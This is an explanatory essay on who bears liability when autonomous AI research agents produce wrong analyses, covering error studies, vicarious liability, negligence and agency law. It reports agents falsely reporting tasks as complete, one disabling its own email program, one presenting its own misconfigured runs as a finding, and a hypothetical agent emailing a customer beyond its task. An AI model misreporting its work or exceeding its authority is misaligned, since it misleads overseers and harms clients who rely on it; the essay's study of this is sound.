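# Liability for errors by autonomous AI research and analysis agents

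## AI research agents, their errors and the basic rules of liability

Liability for errors by AI research agents concerns who must pay when software produces a wrong analysis and someone loses money by relying on it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Consultancies, law firms, auditors and banks now use such agents for work they used to give to junior staff, such as finding documents, extracting figures, running calculations and drafting reports. An agent cannot pay for its mistakes because it is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the loss has to fall on a person or company involved. Who bears the loss also affects how carefully firms check the work before sending it out.

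Judges developed the basic rules of liability with human workers in mind. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Someone who delegates work has a duty to supervise it, and breaches that duty by failing to direct or check the work properly. A professional who causes loss by working with less skill and care than a competent member of the profession commits professional negligence. It is partly unsettled how far these rules apply when a firm gives a junior employee's work to an AI agent.

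*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a spring 2026 discussion among more than twenty members of the country's legal community. Most of them thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They worried more that, in practice, a claimant may have to work out what happened inside a complicated system that several companies built.

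In law, an agent is a person with power to act for someone else, the principal, as when an estate agent negotiates for a seller. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, even if its marketing suggests otherwise.

### An acquisition priced on a wrong figure

An advisory firm charges a client 200,000 for a report on a company the client may buy. Buyers pay more for revenue that recurs every year, such as subscriptions, than for one-off sales. The report lists a large one-off sale from last year as recurring revenue. The client trusts the figure and overpays by 2,000,000.

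A small error can cause a loss of that size. If buyers in this market pay five times annual recurring revenue and nothing for one-off income, putting a single sale of 400,000 in the wrong category would be enough to cause it.

The client's loss and the false figure are the same in the following three versions of the facts, but the human conduct is very different. In version A, a junior analyst at the firm misclassified a sale. In version B, an AI agent misclassified it, and the junior analyst who was supposed to review its report passed it without noticing the error. In version C, the agent made the same error and nobody at the firm checked its report before it went to the client. The only human decisions in version C were to use the agent and to send out what it produced.

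### From instruction to report

The products that AI companies sell as "deep research" run on a fairly simple loop. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe three possible moves. The agent can query a search engine, which returns titles, web addresses and short snippets; fetch a page, which adds the page's full content to the material the model works from; or stop and write. At each turn the model picks the next move based on the instruction and everything it has gathered so far. Agents in business use often have further tools, such as database queries and code execution.

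An agent can make an error before its first search. It starts by breaking the instruction into sub-tasks, and if it leaves out "check which contracts renew", the later steps may never address that question. Errors can also occur during the search. Yu and colleagues found agents that sent vague queries, repeated nearly the same query after it had returned nothing useful, or spent many steps on pages of little relevance. Some stopped before they had the evidence the task required.

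The next stage is reading, where an agent may rely on the search engine's snippet and never open the document behind it. In the acquisition, a sales summary might list "licence income, 400,000" while the contract shows that the customer paid only once. The agent might also open the contract and copy the relevant sentence into its working material, but no later step uses it. A reviewer checking the list of documents consulted would see nothing wrong in that second case.

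In the calculation step, an agent can make the same mistakes people make with spreadsheets, such as using the wrong period or column or counting an item twice. Its drafting errors are less like human ones. If the management presentation and the audited accounts disagree, the agent may use whichever it read first and not mention the conflict. If the report template has a line for recurring revenue and the evidence does not settle the figure, the model may supply a plausible one from its training. In long tasks, the agent may also lose track of the original instruction as material accumulates, so that a client who asked about the quality of revenue receives a discussion of the market.

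Many systems split the job among several agents, which pass work to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested where information gets distorted along the way. They ran three open-source systems from the top of a public leaderboard on 20 research tasks each, and checked sampled sentences from every component against what that component had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copies snippets out of single documents made a mistake in about 4% of samples, compared with about 71% for the component that turns findings into research notes.

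The second number is less bad than it sounds, because it includes true sentences that lost their citations. Not every bad note reaches the final report, either. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports and found that about 85% began with the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report. Roughly three in ten of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its own material did not support, and the rest were citation failures. The choice of model also seems to matter. AI-Q's orchestrator used a leading model and erred in 31% of samples, while a rival system, TrajectoryKit, ran everything on one small model, and its orchestrator erred in 92%. The systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it does mean that whoever configures an agent has some influence over how often it errs.

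### Five kinds of error and how often they occur

An agent may invent a source, misread a real one, calculate wrongly, leave out something important, or do something outside its task. Distinguishing these errors is useful for legal purposes because a check that finds one kind may miss another.

Invented sources are the best-known error, because lawyers have embarrassed themselves by citing them in court. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested some 53,000 web addresses cited by ten models and agents, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents, against 4.8% for the simpler search models.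 Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool of 83 lines of code, dead links fell below 1%.

Misread sources are much more common, and a link checker can't detect them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models on a pool of 130 research questions and compared each claim in their reports with the page it cited. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reader who checks only that a source exists and looks relevant will therefore often trust a claim that the source doesn't support.

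The figure needs some discounting. An AI model judged the claims, calibrated against a human review of 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and it failed a claim whenever the page left it uncertain. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it will have checked some sentences against sources that were not meant to support them. An unsupported claim may also still be true. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) measures accuracy more directly, by rating the statements in commercial systems' reports as correct or not. The share rated correct ranges from 59% for Perplexity's agent to 77% for Google's. The two methods are quite different but give similar ranges, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly off. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

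An agent that searches more can make more mistakes. When Onweller and colleagues increased the number of tool calls (searches and page fetches) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that were supported fell from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4, even though the links still worked and the pages stayed relevant. They attribute this to models mixing up facts when they have to combine too much material. That may be right, but volume alone can't explain the errors, because in *DeepResearchEval* Google's agent made the most statements per report, about 87, and also had the highest share correct.

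Wrong calculations include cases where the arithmetic is correct but the interpretation is wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Similarly, in the acquisition error, the 400,000 is a real payment and the sum is correct, but the report's interpretation of the payment is wrong.

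Omissions are harder to count, because the tests of citations and statements above only examine what a report contains. Yet a legal claim may rest entirely on a missing warning. A report that gave last year's revenue accurately but did not mention that a large part of it would not recur could cost the client as much as one with a false figure.

Acts outside the task are a different problem because the harm can occur before anyone reads the report. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and direct control of a computer. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program without checking that the secret was gone. Several reported tasks as complete when they were not. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the study shows that such things can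 happen but not how often. An agent that can only search and read can do far less damage. But if the advisory firm's agent could send email, it might write to the target's largest customer to ask whether its purchase would recur. That could reveal a confidential bid even if the agent got the right answer.

None of these measurements shows whether a whole piece of work is good enough to hand over. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in October 2026 by giving six models eleven tasks from its own work, including short research reports, data-centre analysis and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new hire would have and one attempt with no human help, as Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues treat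 that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that again none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart, the leading companies' models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on work that called for broader judgment, such as interpreting results.

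These results come from one organisation, which marked a small set of tasks against its own house standards. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do tilts the set towards those they can't. Still, research reports and data analysis are close to what an advisory firm sells, and the results don't support sending out such work unread.

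### The parties

IMDA lists seven kinds of participants involved with an AI agent, from the companies that supply models and tools to the people its actions affect. Five roles matter for a research report.

The developer builds the AI model or the agent product. Often one company builds the model and another licenses it to build the product. The deployer, here the advisory firm, uses the agent for its own business or for its clients. A supervising professional at that firm, typically a partner or manager, is in charge of the job and puts their name on the report. The client commissions the report and pays for it. A third party, such as a bank that lends the client part of the purchase price, may also rely on the report without having paid for it.

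One company can hold several of these roles. If the advisory firm builds its own agent on a licensed model, it is both developer and deployer. If the client stops using the advisory firm and runs an agent itself, it becomes both deployer and victim, and the only other party it can blame is the developer.

### Contract, negligence and strict liability

The client's most obvious route to compensation is its contract with the advisory firm. Advisers usually promise reasonable care and skill, not correct conclusions, so the client has to show that the work fell short of that standard, and the wrong figure alone may not be enough. The contract may also cap what the firm has to pay. If the cap equalled the fee, the client could recover only 200,000 of its 2,000,000 loss, unless a court refused to enforce the clause. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can sue on it, a rule called privity.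 The bank in the example has no contract with the advisory firm, and the client probably has none with the developer.

Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and it can apply to people who never made an agreement. Negligence is the most important tort here. IMDA sets out its elements, which are much the same across common law countries. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, which for an adviser is that of a competent professional. The breach must have caused the loss, the loss must not be too remote from it, and the claimant has to prove the amount. In the acquisition, the firm's carelessness caused a loss only if the client would have paid less, or walked away, had it seen the correct figure.

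Remoteness depends largely on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. Some lawyers think the unpredictability of AI agents creates a gap here, though it looks narrow for research errors. As members of IMDA's group pointed out, courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact manner in which it happened. An advisory firm may not know how its agent will misread a contract, but it can easily foresee that a wrong revenue figure will lead a buyer to pay too much. The published error rates also make it hard to call wrong figures a surprise.

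The larger obstacle is that the client's 2,000,000 is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are wary of awarding damages for such loss in negligence, because one careless statement can reach many people and cost them money. They do allow recovery in some relationships, typically where an adviser took on responsibility to a particular person who then relied on the advice. The client easily fits that description. The bank's claim would be harder, and might depend on whether the firm knew that a lender would read the report and for what purpose.

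Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault. The textbook example is the English case of Rylands v Fletcher, from 1868, in which water from a landowner's burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine and the landowner had to pay although he had not been careless. Some members of IMDA's group saw a useful analogy with an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly. Others did not want to class AI agents with the "dangerous things" that the rule covers, and a spreadsheet error does seem much less dangerous than a flood. The group found strict liability attractive more generally because it would spare victims a costly argument over which company in the chain was to blame, but it also saw a risk of liability without clear limits.

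Vicarious liability is strict only in that the employer need not have been at fault. Someone must still have committed a wrong for which the employer can answer. In version A that person is easy to identify. In version C, software made the error rather than an employee, and software cannot commit a tort.

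## An employer's liability for a junior employee's error

In version A of the acquisition, where a junior analyst misclassified the sale, the client has good reason to sue the firm rather than the analyst. The firm has assets and insurance, while few junior analysts could pay 2,000,000. Vicarious liability lets the client sue the firm even if it hired, trained and supervised the analyst carefully. The client must show that the analyst was the firm's employee or in a very similar position and committed a wrong, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the analyst's job.

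English judges usually speak of two stages, the relationship and the connection. They spend little time on the wrong itself because it is obvious in most cases, but the claim still depends on it. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), a unanimous UK Supreme Court decision, Lord Burrows explained that an employer is vicariously liable because someone else committed a tort by breaching a duty that they owed to the claimant. The employer need not have owed the claimant any duty itself.

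The US rule has the same structure. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarizes US common law, and courts often follow it. Under section 2.04, employers are liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of employment. Section 7.07 defines "employee" and "scope of employment".

### Employees and independent contractors

An analyst on the payroll is an employee. Under section 7.07, a person is an employee if the employer can control how they do the work, even if the work is unpaid. English courts can also impose vicarious liability in relationships "akin to employment". In Cox v Ministry of Justice (2016), one of the cases Burrows reviewed, a prisoner working in a prison kitchen carelessly dropped a bag of rice on the claimant's back. The ministry did not employ him, but it was vicariously liable because his work was part of running the prison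 and directly benefited the prison service.

For borderline cases, Burrows listed features a court may consider, including how integral the work is to the organisation, how much control the organisation has over it, who benefits, how people get and lose the role, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy. By those criteria, an unpaid intern who drafted part of the acquisition report would probably count.

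An employer is usually not vicariously liable for wrongs committed by an independent contractor. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a self-employed doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants. Barclays arranged the appointments and chose the questions on the form. But it paid the doctor a fee per report, he could refuse an examination, and he had other patients and clients. The court held that he was in business on his own account, so the bank was not vicariously liable for any assaults. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, observed that a bank makes similar arrangements with its window cleaners or auditors.

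Professional firms often buy in work on similar terms. If the advisory firm had sent the revenue analysis to a freelance accountant with clients of her own, it would probably not be vicariously liable for her carelessness. The firm might still be liable for a wrong of its own, such as breaking its contract with the client, or being careless in choosing the freelancer or checking her work. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this primary liability, as opposed to an employer's secondary liability for its staff.

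It is harder to say whether a firm is liable for the errors of agency workers who spend months on its team. Lady Hale accepted that some people who are technically self-employed may be "effectively part and parcel of the employer's business", so the label in the contract does not settle the question.

### A wrong of the employee's own

A firm is vicariously liable for an analyst's wrong figure only if the analyst committed a tort, such as negligence. If the licence contract was ambiguous and a competent analyst could have read the 400,000 as an annual fee, the analyst was not negligent and the firm is not vicariously liable. The law of professional negligence determines how much care a junior must take. The requirement of a tort is also the main obstacle to vicarious liability when software makes the error.

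The analyst must also have personally owed the client a duty of care. This is rarely in doubt in accident cases. For example, a delivery driver owes a duty to everyone on the road. But the client's loss is purely economic, so the duty depends on whether the analyst took on responsibility to the client. It is not obvious that a junior employee does so by working on a report that the firm sells under its own name.

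Merrett v Babb, a 2001 Court of Appeal decision, is the strongest English authority that an employee can be personally liable for an error at work. The Law Gazette's *Negligence* report describes how an employed surveyor valued a house for a building society, knowing that the buyers would rely on his report and not pay for their own survey. He did not report sufficiently on cracks in the building, and the court held him personally liable to the buyers. The law firm Wright Hassall notes in *Courts dismiss two Merrett v Babb type professional negligence claims* that the buyers had never met him and that the fee had gone to his employer.

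As that title indicates, courts have since rejected similar claims against individual surveyors. In an opinion published in Queensland Judgments, an appeal judge was not finally persuaded by the leading English authority on the personal liability of employed professionals, and added that each case will depend largely on its own facts. The question of personal liability therefore remains unsettled, and it matters more for analysts than for drivers.

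### Bad work, disobedience and private ventures

The last element is a link between the wrong and the job. Under the English test, as Burrows restated it, the wrong must be "so closely connected with acts that the tortfeasor was authorised to do" that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of employment. The employer need not have authorised the wrong itself, since no employer authorises negligence. Under an older formula, which the legal writer Sir John Salmond gave in 1907, an employer is liable for an unauthorised way of doing an authorised act, such as classifying revenue badly when the employee's job is to classify it.

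In the US, section 7.07 covers an employee doing assigned work or otherwise acting subject to the employer's control. It excludes "an independent course of conduct" in which the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. State law may be worded differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025), a model jury instruction, covers conduct that is reasonably related to the employee's kind of task or reasonably foreseeable given the employer's business.

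Breaking an instruction does not by itself take an employee outside these tests. Suppose the firm told the analyst to open every contract worth more than 100,000, and the analyst relied on the sales summary to save time. The analyst breached a duty to the firm, which section 8.09 of the Restatement recognises, but was still doing the firm's work for its client. The same would probably be true of an analyst who pasted the sales data into a chatbot that the firm had banned.

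An employer is not liable if the employee was not acting for the employer at all. isurv's case note for surveyors, *Kooragang Investments Pty Ltd v Richardson & Wrench Ltd*, describes a valuation firm that told its staff to stop working for a client with unpaid fees. One employee kept valuing property at that client's offices, typed the valuations on the firm's headed paper and signed in its name. Two of them were negligent, and the company that had relied on them sued the firm. In 1981 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the firm was not liable. Valuing property was the employee's job, but these valuations had nothing to do with the firm's business and served only his own interests. Lord Wilberforce, quoted in the law site swarb's entry on *Kooragang Investments Pty Ltd v Richardson and Wrench Ltd*, said an employee may "so clearly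 depart from the scope of his employment" that the employer is not liable.

The claimants in that case had never dealt with the employee or relied on his authority as a valuer. A firm can be liable even for an employee's fraud if it has led people to trust him. In *Alliance & Leicester Building Society and others v Edgestop Ltd and others*, reported in the Estates Gazette, an unqualified employee of a firm of estate agents and valuers gave lenders fraudulent valuations of eight hotels. The High Court held the firm liable along with him because it had represented to the lenders, by its conduct, that he had authority.

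Harm that an employee causes out of spite is a clearer exception to the employer's liability. An internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons was asked to send payroll data to the company's external auditors. He did, but he also kept a copy and put it online because he resented a disciplinary warning. The employees whose data he published lost their claim against the company in the UK Supreme Court (*WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, 2020). His job had given him the opportunity to publish the data, but the court held that this was not enough to make Morrisons liable.

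### What the junior may have to pay

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well as the employee, so a claimant can sue either or both. Usually only the employer is worth suing, but the employer may no longer exist. In Merrett v Babb, the surveyor's firm had ceased business and the surveyor had no insurance. The Estates Gazette concluded that employed professionals should check whether their employer's indemnity policy covers them personally, and whether the cover continues after they leave.

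The employer can also sue the employee to recover the damages. In January 1949 a lorry driver named Lister reversed into his father, who worked for the same company, Romford Ice and Cold Storage. The father won £1,600 in damages from the company, which was vicariously liable for his son's negligence. The company's insurers paid and then, without the company's consent, sued the son to recover the money. They relied on subrogation, an insurer's right to bring the claims of the party it has paid. In 1957 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld their claim. All the judges agreed that an employee owes the employer a contractual duty to take care. By three to two, they refused to read into the driver's contract a promise that the employer would protect him through insurance.

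The decision caused enough alarm that the government set up a committee. Its report, the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), found only a handful of cases of employers recovering money in this way. One court had ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years. In another case, involving more than £9,000, the employer was really seeking the money from the employee's insurers.

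The committee thought employers had obvious reasons not to sue their employees. A reasonable employer expects occasional slips and does not make staff pay for them, and it is likely to dismiss someone guilty of serious misconduct rather than spend time suing. Employers and insurers also knew that regular claims against workers would badly damage industrial relations. In 1953, some insurers had made a "gentleman's agreement" not to sue an insured company's employees without its consent, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. The committee concluded that legislation was unnecessary.

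That evidence is old and comes mostly from manual work, but the reasons apply well to an advisory firm. Suing the analyst would recover a tiny part of the 2,000,000 and make it harder to hire the next one. The agreement would not help the analyst, because it covered only damages paid to injured fellow employees. The committee also wondered whether the law should protect professionals and executives who could afford their own insurance. The employer's right still seems to exist in England. LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, a student case summary updated in March 2026, treats the decision as good law, but the Queensland judge was not convinced that it is still the law there.

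### Why an employer pays without being at fault

Judges have never fully agreed on why vicarious liability exists. Lord Pearce said in 1965 that it had grown from "social convenience and rough justice". *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) describes his remark as still apt.

The simplest justification is that employers can usually afford to compensate victims and employees usually can't. That explains why victims want the rule, but not why the employer should pay rather than some other wealthy party. A better argument from the same facts is that employers can spread losses. If the advisory firm sells 500 reports a year at 200,000 each and one of them causes a loss of 2,000,000, adding 4,000, or 2%, to each fee would cover it. The firm can also share the cost with its competitors through insurance.

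Control is a weaker reason for holding an employer liable than it may seem. An employer can tell an analyst which documents to read, but it cannot watch every judgment, and the more skilled the employee, the less the employer directs the work. According to Burrows, Lord Reed gave limited importance in Cox to both control and the employer's ability to pay as justifications for vicarious liability. Control is more useful for identifying who is an employee than for explaining why the employer should pay for what an employee does.

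Another argument is that liability gives employers a reason to prevent errors, including through training and checks beyond what negligence law requires. How well this works depends on what the employer can observe and how much checking costs. Canada's Supreme Court treated deterrence as central in Bazley v Curry (1999), but Lord Reed noted in 2017 that it had not been part of the reasoning in English cases.

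English judges now favour the idea that a business which benefits from people's work should also bear the cost of the wrongs they commit in doing it. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* applies a similar principle to agency law as a whole, that people who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences. This is probably the best justification, but it doesn't fit the rule exactly. Businesses also benefit from the work of independent contractors, yet they are generally not liable for contractors' torts. One possible explanation is that a contractor is a separate business with its own risks and insurance. It is harder to explain why the rule requires the employee to have committed a tort, because a blameless mistake by the analyst is just as much a risk of the firm's business as a careless one, and costs the client as much.

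Burrows held that judges can decide the vast majority of cases by applying the tests for vicarious liability without going back to the policy behind them, though the policy is a useful final check in difficult cases. Arguing that a business should bear the risks it creates is therefore not enough to establish vicarious liability in a new situation, such as the use of an AI agent.

### The misclassified sale

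In version A, the employment relationship and the link with the job are easy to establish because the firm employed the analyst and assigned them to sort the target's revenue. The analyst was probably also negligent if they relied on a line in the sales summary when the contract, which showed a single payment, was available.

It is doubtful whether the analyst owes the client a personal duty. The surveyor in Merrett v Babb produced the valuation himself and knew that the buyers would rely on it, whereas the analyst contributed some figures to a report that a partner approved and the firm issued. If a court did find a duty, the firm would be vicariously liable for the whole loss, even if the partner had reviewed the report carefully. If it found none, the client would have to rely on the firm's own duties, especially those in its contract.

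For this client the difference may be small, because a contractual cap will often cover claims in negligence as well. The client might then try to recover the rest from the analyst, since an employee can be liable even where the employer has excluded its own liability by contract. Advisers' terms often rule out claims against individual staff for that reason. The doubt matters more to the bank, which cannot sue on the contract. To hold the firm vicariously liable, the bank would have to show that a junior analyst had taken on responsibility to it, though the analyst may not have known that any lender would see the report.

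## Whether a deployer can be vicariously liable for an AI agent

In versions B and C of the acquisition, an AI agent misclassified the sale. Vicarious liability depends on someone else's tort. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the client a duty of care or breach one.

Very few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts, as the barrister Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The best guide to what judges might decide is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026 and which deals with unintended harm. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

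The Statement does not bind any court, but in *AI and liability* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive. That seems likely, since the High Court relied on the Taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets when it treated bitcoin as property.

The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for the act of an AI tool, because vicarious liability arises only from the act of another legal person who is liable for the harm. It took this view in its draft and, as Mishcon de Reya explain, kept it after a public consultation. It accepts, however, that an employer can be vicariously liable for a person who uses AI negligently.

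US agency law has a similar starting point. A comment in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. If a program malfunctions, even in a way its user never anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty tool. The 2006 comment describes the position "at present", which leaves some room for change.

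Under either view, a firm can be liable for its own carelessness. For example, a court can ask whether an accountant should have relied on a faulty calculator without asking whether the calculator was negligent.

### The analogy with an employee

Some American scholars would extend vicarious liability to harm caused by AI systems. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" employee, one who cannot pay damages even if the victim wins in court. Victims can do little to protect themselves, but the person or company behind the system, whom Lior calls the principal, can take precautions and buy insurance. Lior would therefore hold the principal strictly liable, much as an employer is for its staff.

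Strict liability could also affect how much a firm uses AI, which negligence law mostly does not address. Suppose that even after reasonable checks, an agent's report is one percentage point more likely than an analyst's to cause a loss of 2,000,000. That adds 20,000 to the expected loss on each report. If the agent saves the firm 15,000 in salaries per report, the switch costs more than it saves. Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care can keep the 15,000 and leave the extra losses to its clients. A strictly liable firm would have to pay for those losses and might go back to analysts.

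Lior does not want to give machines rights or duties. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the general form of proposals like Lior's. A user or developer would be liable whenever an AI system did something that would be a tort if the system were a legal person. The law would treat the system as a legal agent for this purpose only, without making it a person.

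One attraction of vicarious liability is that it treats AI errors as ordinary. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that AI is uniquely disruptive and therefore doubt that developers and deployers should be liable. Human employees also make mistakes, and employers have long had to pay for them.

Lior acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. Because an AI system cannot be liable, its principal's liability is technically primary rather than vicarious. She notes that this makes no difference to the victim, though it may affect the principal's insurance and its chances of recovering the money from someone else.

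An employer's vicarious liability depends on an employee's tort, while under Lior's proposal a principal could be liable even if nobody had committed one. That would be a new kind of strict liability, despite being called vicarious. A legislature could create it, but an English judge would struggle to do so after the Barry Congregation case, which gave the legal tests priority over policy.

### The employer and the job

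If a court applied vicarious liability even though an AI agent is not a legal person, it would still have to decide whose employee the agent resembled. The advisory firm gives the agent its tasks, which looks like employment. But the same model may be used by thousands of other firms, run on the developer's computers and change whenever the developer updates it. In those respects, the agent is more like an independent contractor, such as the doctor in the Barclays case.

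Lior accepts that identifying the principal is a problem but thinks it is manageable. In one of her examples, a company chooses the measures an algorithm uses and acts on its recommendations, which turn out to be discriminatory. She would treat the company as the only principal. The case for sharing responsibility would be stronger if the designer had built in the measures. On this approach, the advisory firm would be a principal for a report it commissioned and sold, and the developer might also be one if its product had a built-in rule for sorting revenue.

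Lior and Ramakrishnan disagree about which of an AI agent's acts would fall within the scope of its employment. Lior argues that none can fall outside it, because an AI system exists only to serve its principal's purposes and is not truly autonomous. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. He thinks treating that fraud as within the scope of employment would badly strain the doctrine.

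Ramakrishnan's view fits current agents better, because the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes did damaging things that nobody had asked for. The dispute hardly matters for research errors, though, because an agent that sorts revenue wrongly is still doing its assigned job. Even an unauthorised email to the target's largest customer would be an attempt to do that job, so it would probably fall within the scope of employment.

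Some of Ramakrishnan's other objections apply mainly to developers, his chief concern. He points out that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf in any ordinary sense. Deployers are in a different position because the agent is working for them when the error occurs.

### Where agency law fits

Vicarious liability for employees is only one part of agency law, which also covers when a legal agent can bind a principal to a contract and what the two owe each other. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) conclude that agency law is useful for spotting problems, but that applying it directly to AI agents is not the best way to manage them.

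One difficulty is that legal agency requires the principal to agree that the legal agent will act on their behalf, and the legal agent to agree to do so under the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything. It also has no career to protect, so the threat of dismissal, which helps keep human legal agents in line, has no obvious equivalent. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, which Desai and Riedl cite, examines the gap between what an AI agent and its principal know, and the cost of monitoring the agent. Both problems are familiar in agency law, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

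The rules on authority apply more easily to AI agents. Desai and Riedl describe a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others would have cost $100 or $75. Whether the assistant had authority to make that choice depends on what they could reasonably believe the manager wanted.

If an advisory firm tells an AI agent to "establish how much of the revenue recurs", the instruction may or may not imply authority to write to the target's customers. Desai and Riedl would rely partly on engineering to prevent this problem. Programs send each other requests through interfaces called APIs, which can refuse requests that are not allowed. The firm could avoid a later argument about implied authority by giving the agent no access to email.

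None of this helps much with the misclassified sale, because the agent was authorized to read the contracts and sort the revenue but did the work badly.

### What counts as carelessness by a machine

Before a court can hold a deployer vicariously liable for an AI agent's negligence, it needs a way to decide whether the agent was negligent. Ramakrishnan finds intentional wrongs easier to handle. He argues that if an AI agent can pursue goals, it can have the intention these wrongs require, whether or not it is conscious. Negligence is harder because a model may produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could examine and call unreasonable.

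Research agents often leave more evidence than that. A log may show that the agent read the sales summary but never opened the contract. A court could then ask whether a competent analyst would have opened it, as it would in version A, so the comparison with a human works quite well here.

Judging the agent against a careful human works less well if the court compares error rates. Suppose careful analysts misclassify three sales in a hundred and the agent misclassifies one. By that measure the agent is better than a careful human and never negligent, even if its one error is a blunder that no analyst would make. Courts do not give people this benefit, since an analyst can be liable for one careless report even after ten excellent years.

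Ramakrishnan adds that the comparison may become circular. In his example, most doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, so the model's error rate is roughly the profession's, and its performance can hardly fall below the professional standard. The same could happen if most advisory firms used the same product to sort revenue.

Comparing the agent with other AI systems does not solve this problem. A court would have to choose the comparison group, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to do it. The court could include only models with the same architecture or computing power, or only those doing similar work. It could compare models alone or complete systems with their tools. The comparison could also set a very low standard. Even the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested often made unsupported claims, so an agent could make many and still be typical.

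A third possibility is to compare the agent's output with the correct answer and treat every error as a breach. This is simple for questions that have a correct answer, though a forecast of next year's revenue does not have one. But it holds the machine to a stricter standard than a person. The firm would be liable for an agent that misread an ambiguous contract, even if it would not be vicariously liable for an analyst who reasonably misread it in the same way. Lior might accept that result, since she favours strict liability, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the agent like an employee.

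The conduct of a competent human is probably the best of these standards for an advisory report. The client paid for professional work, and a court can still examine the methods of plenty of human analysts. Ramakrishnan's harder cases, such as an AI system that runs a house and accidentally burns it down, have no such human counterpart. The standard will become less useful if people stop doing this kind of analysis.

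Even with a good standard, asking whether the machine was careful can miss the real fault. Ramakrishnan describes a model that wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, it might count as negligent. If it took the answer from a database its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer was careless about the database. He finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on this difference.

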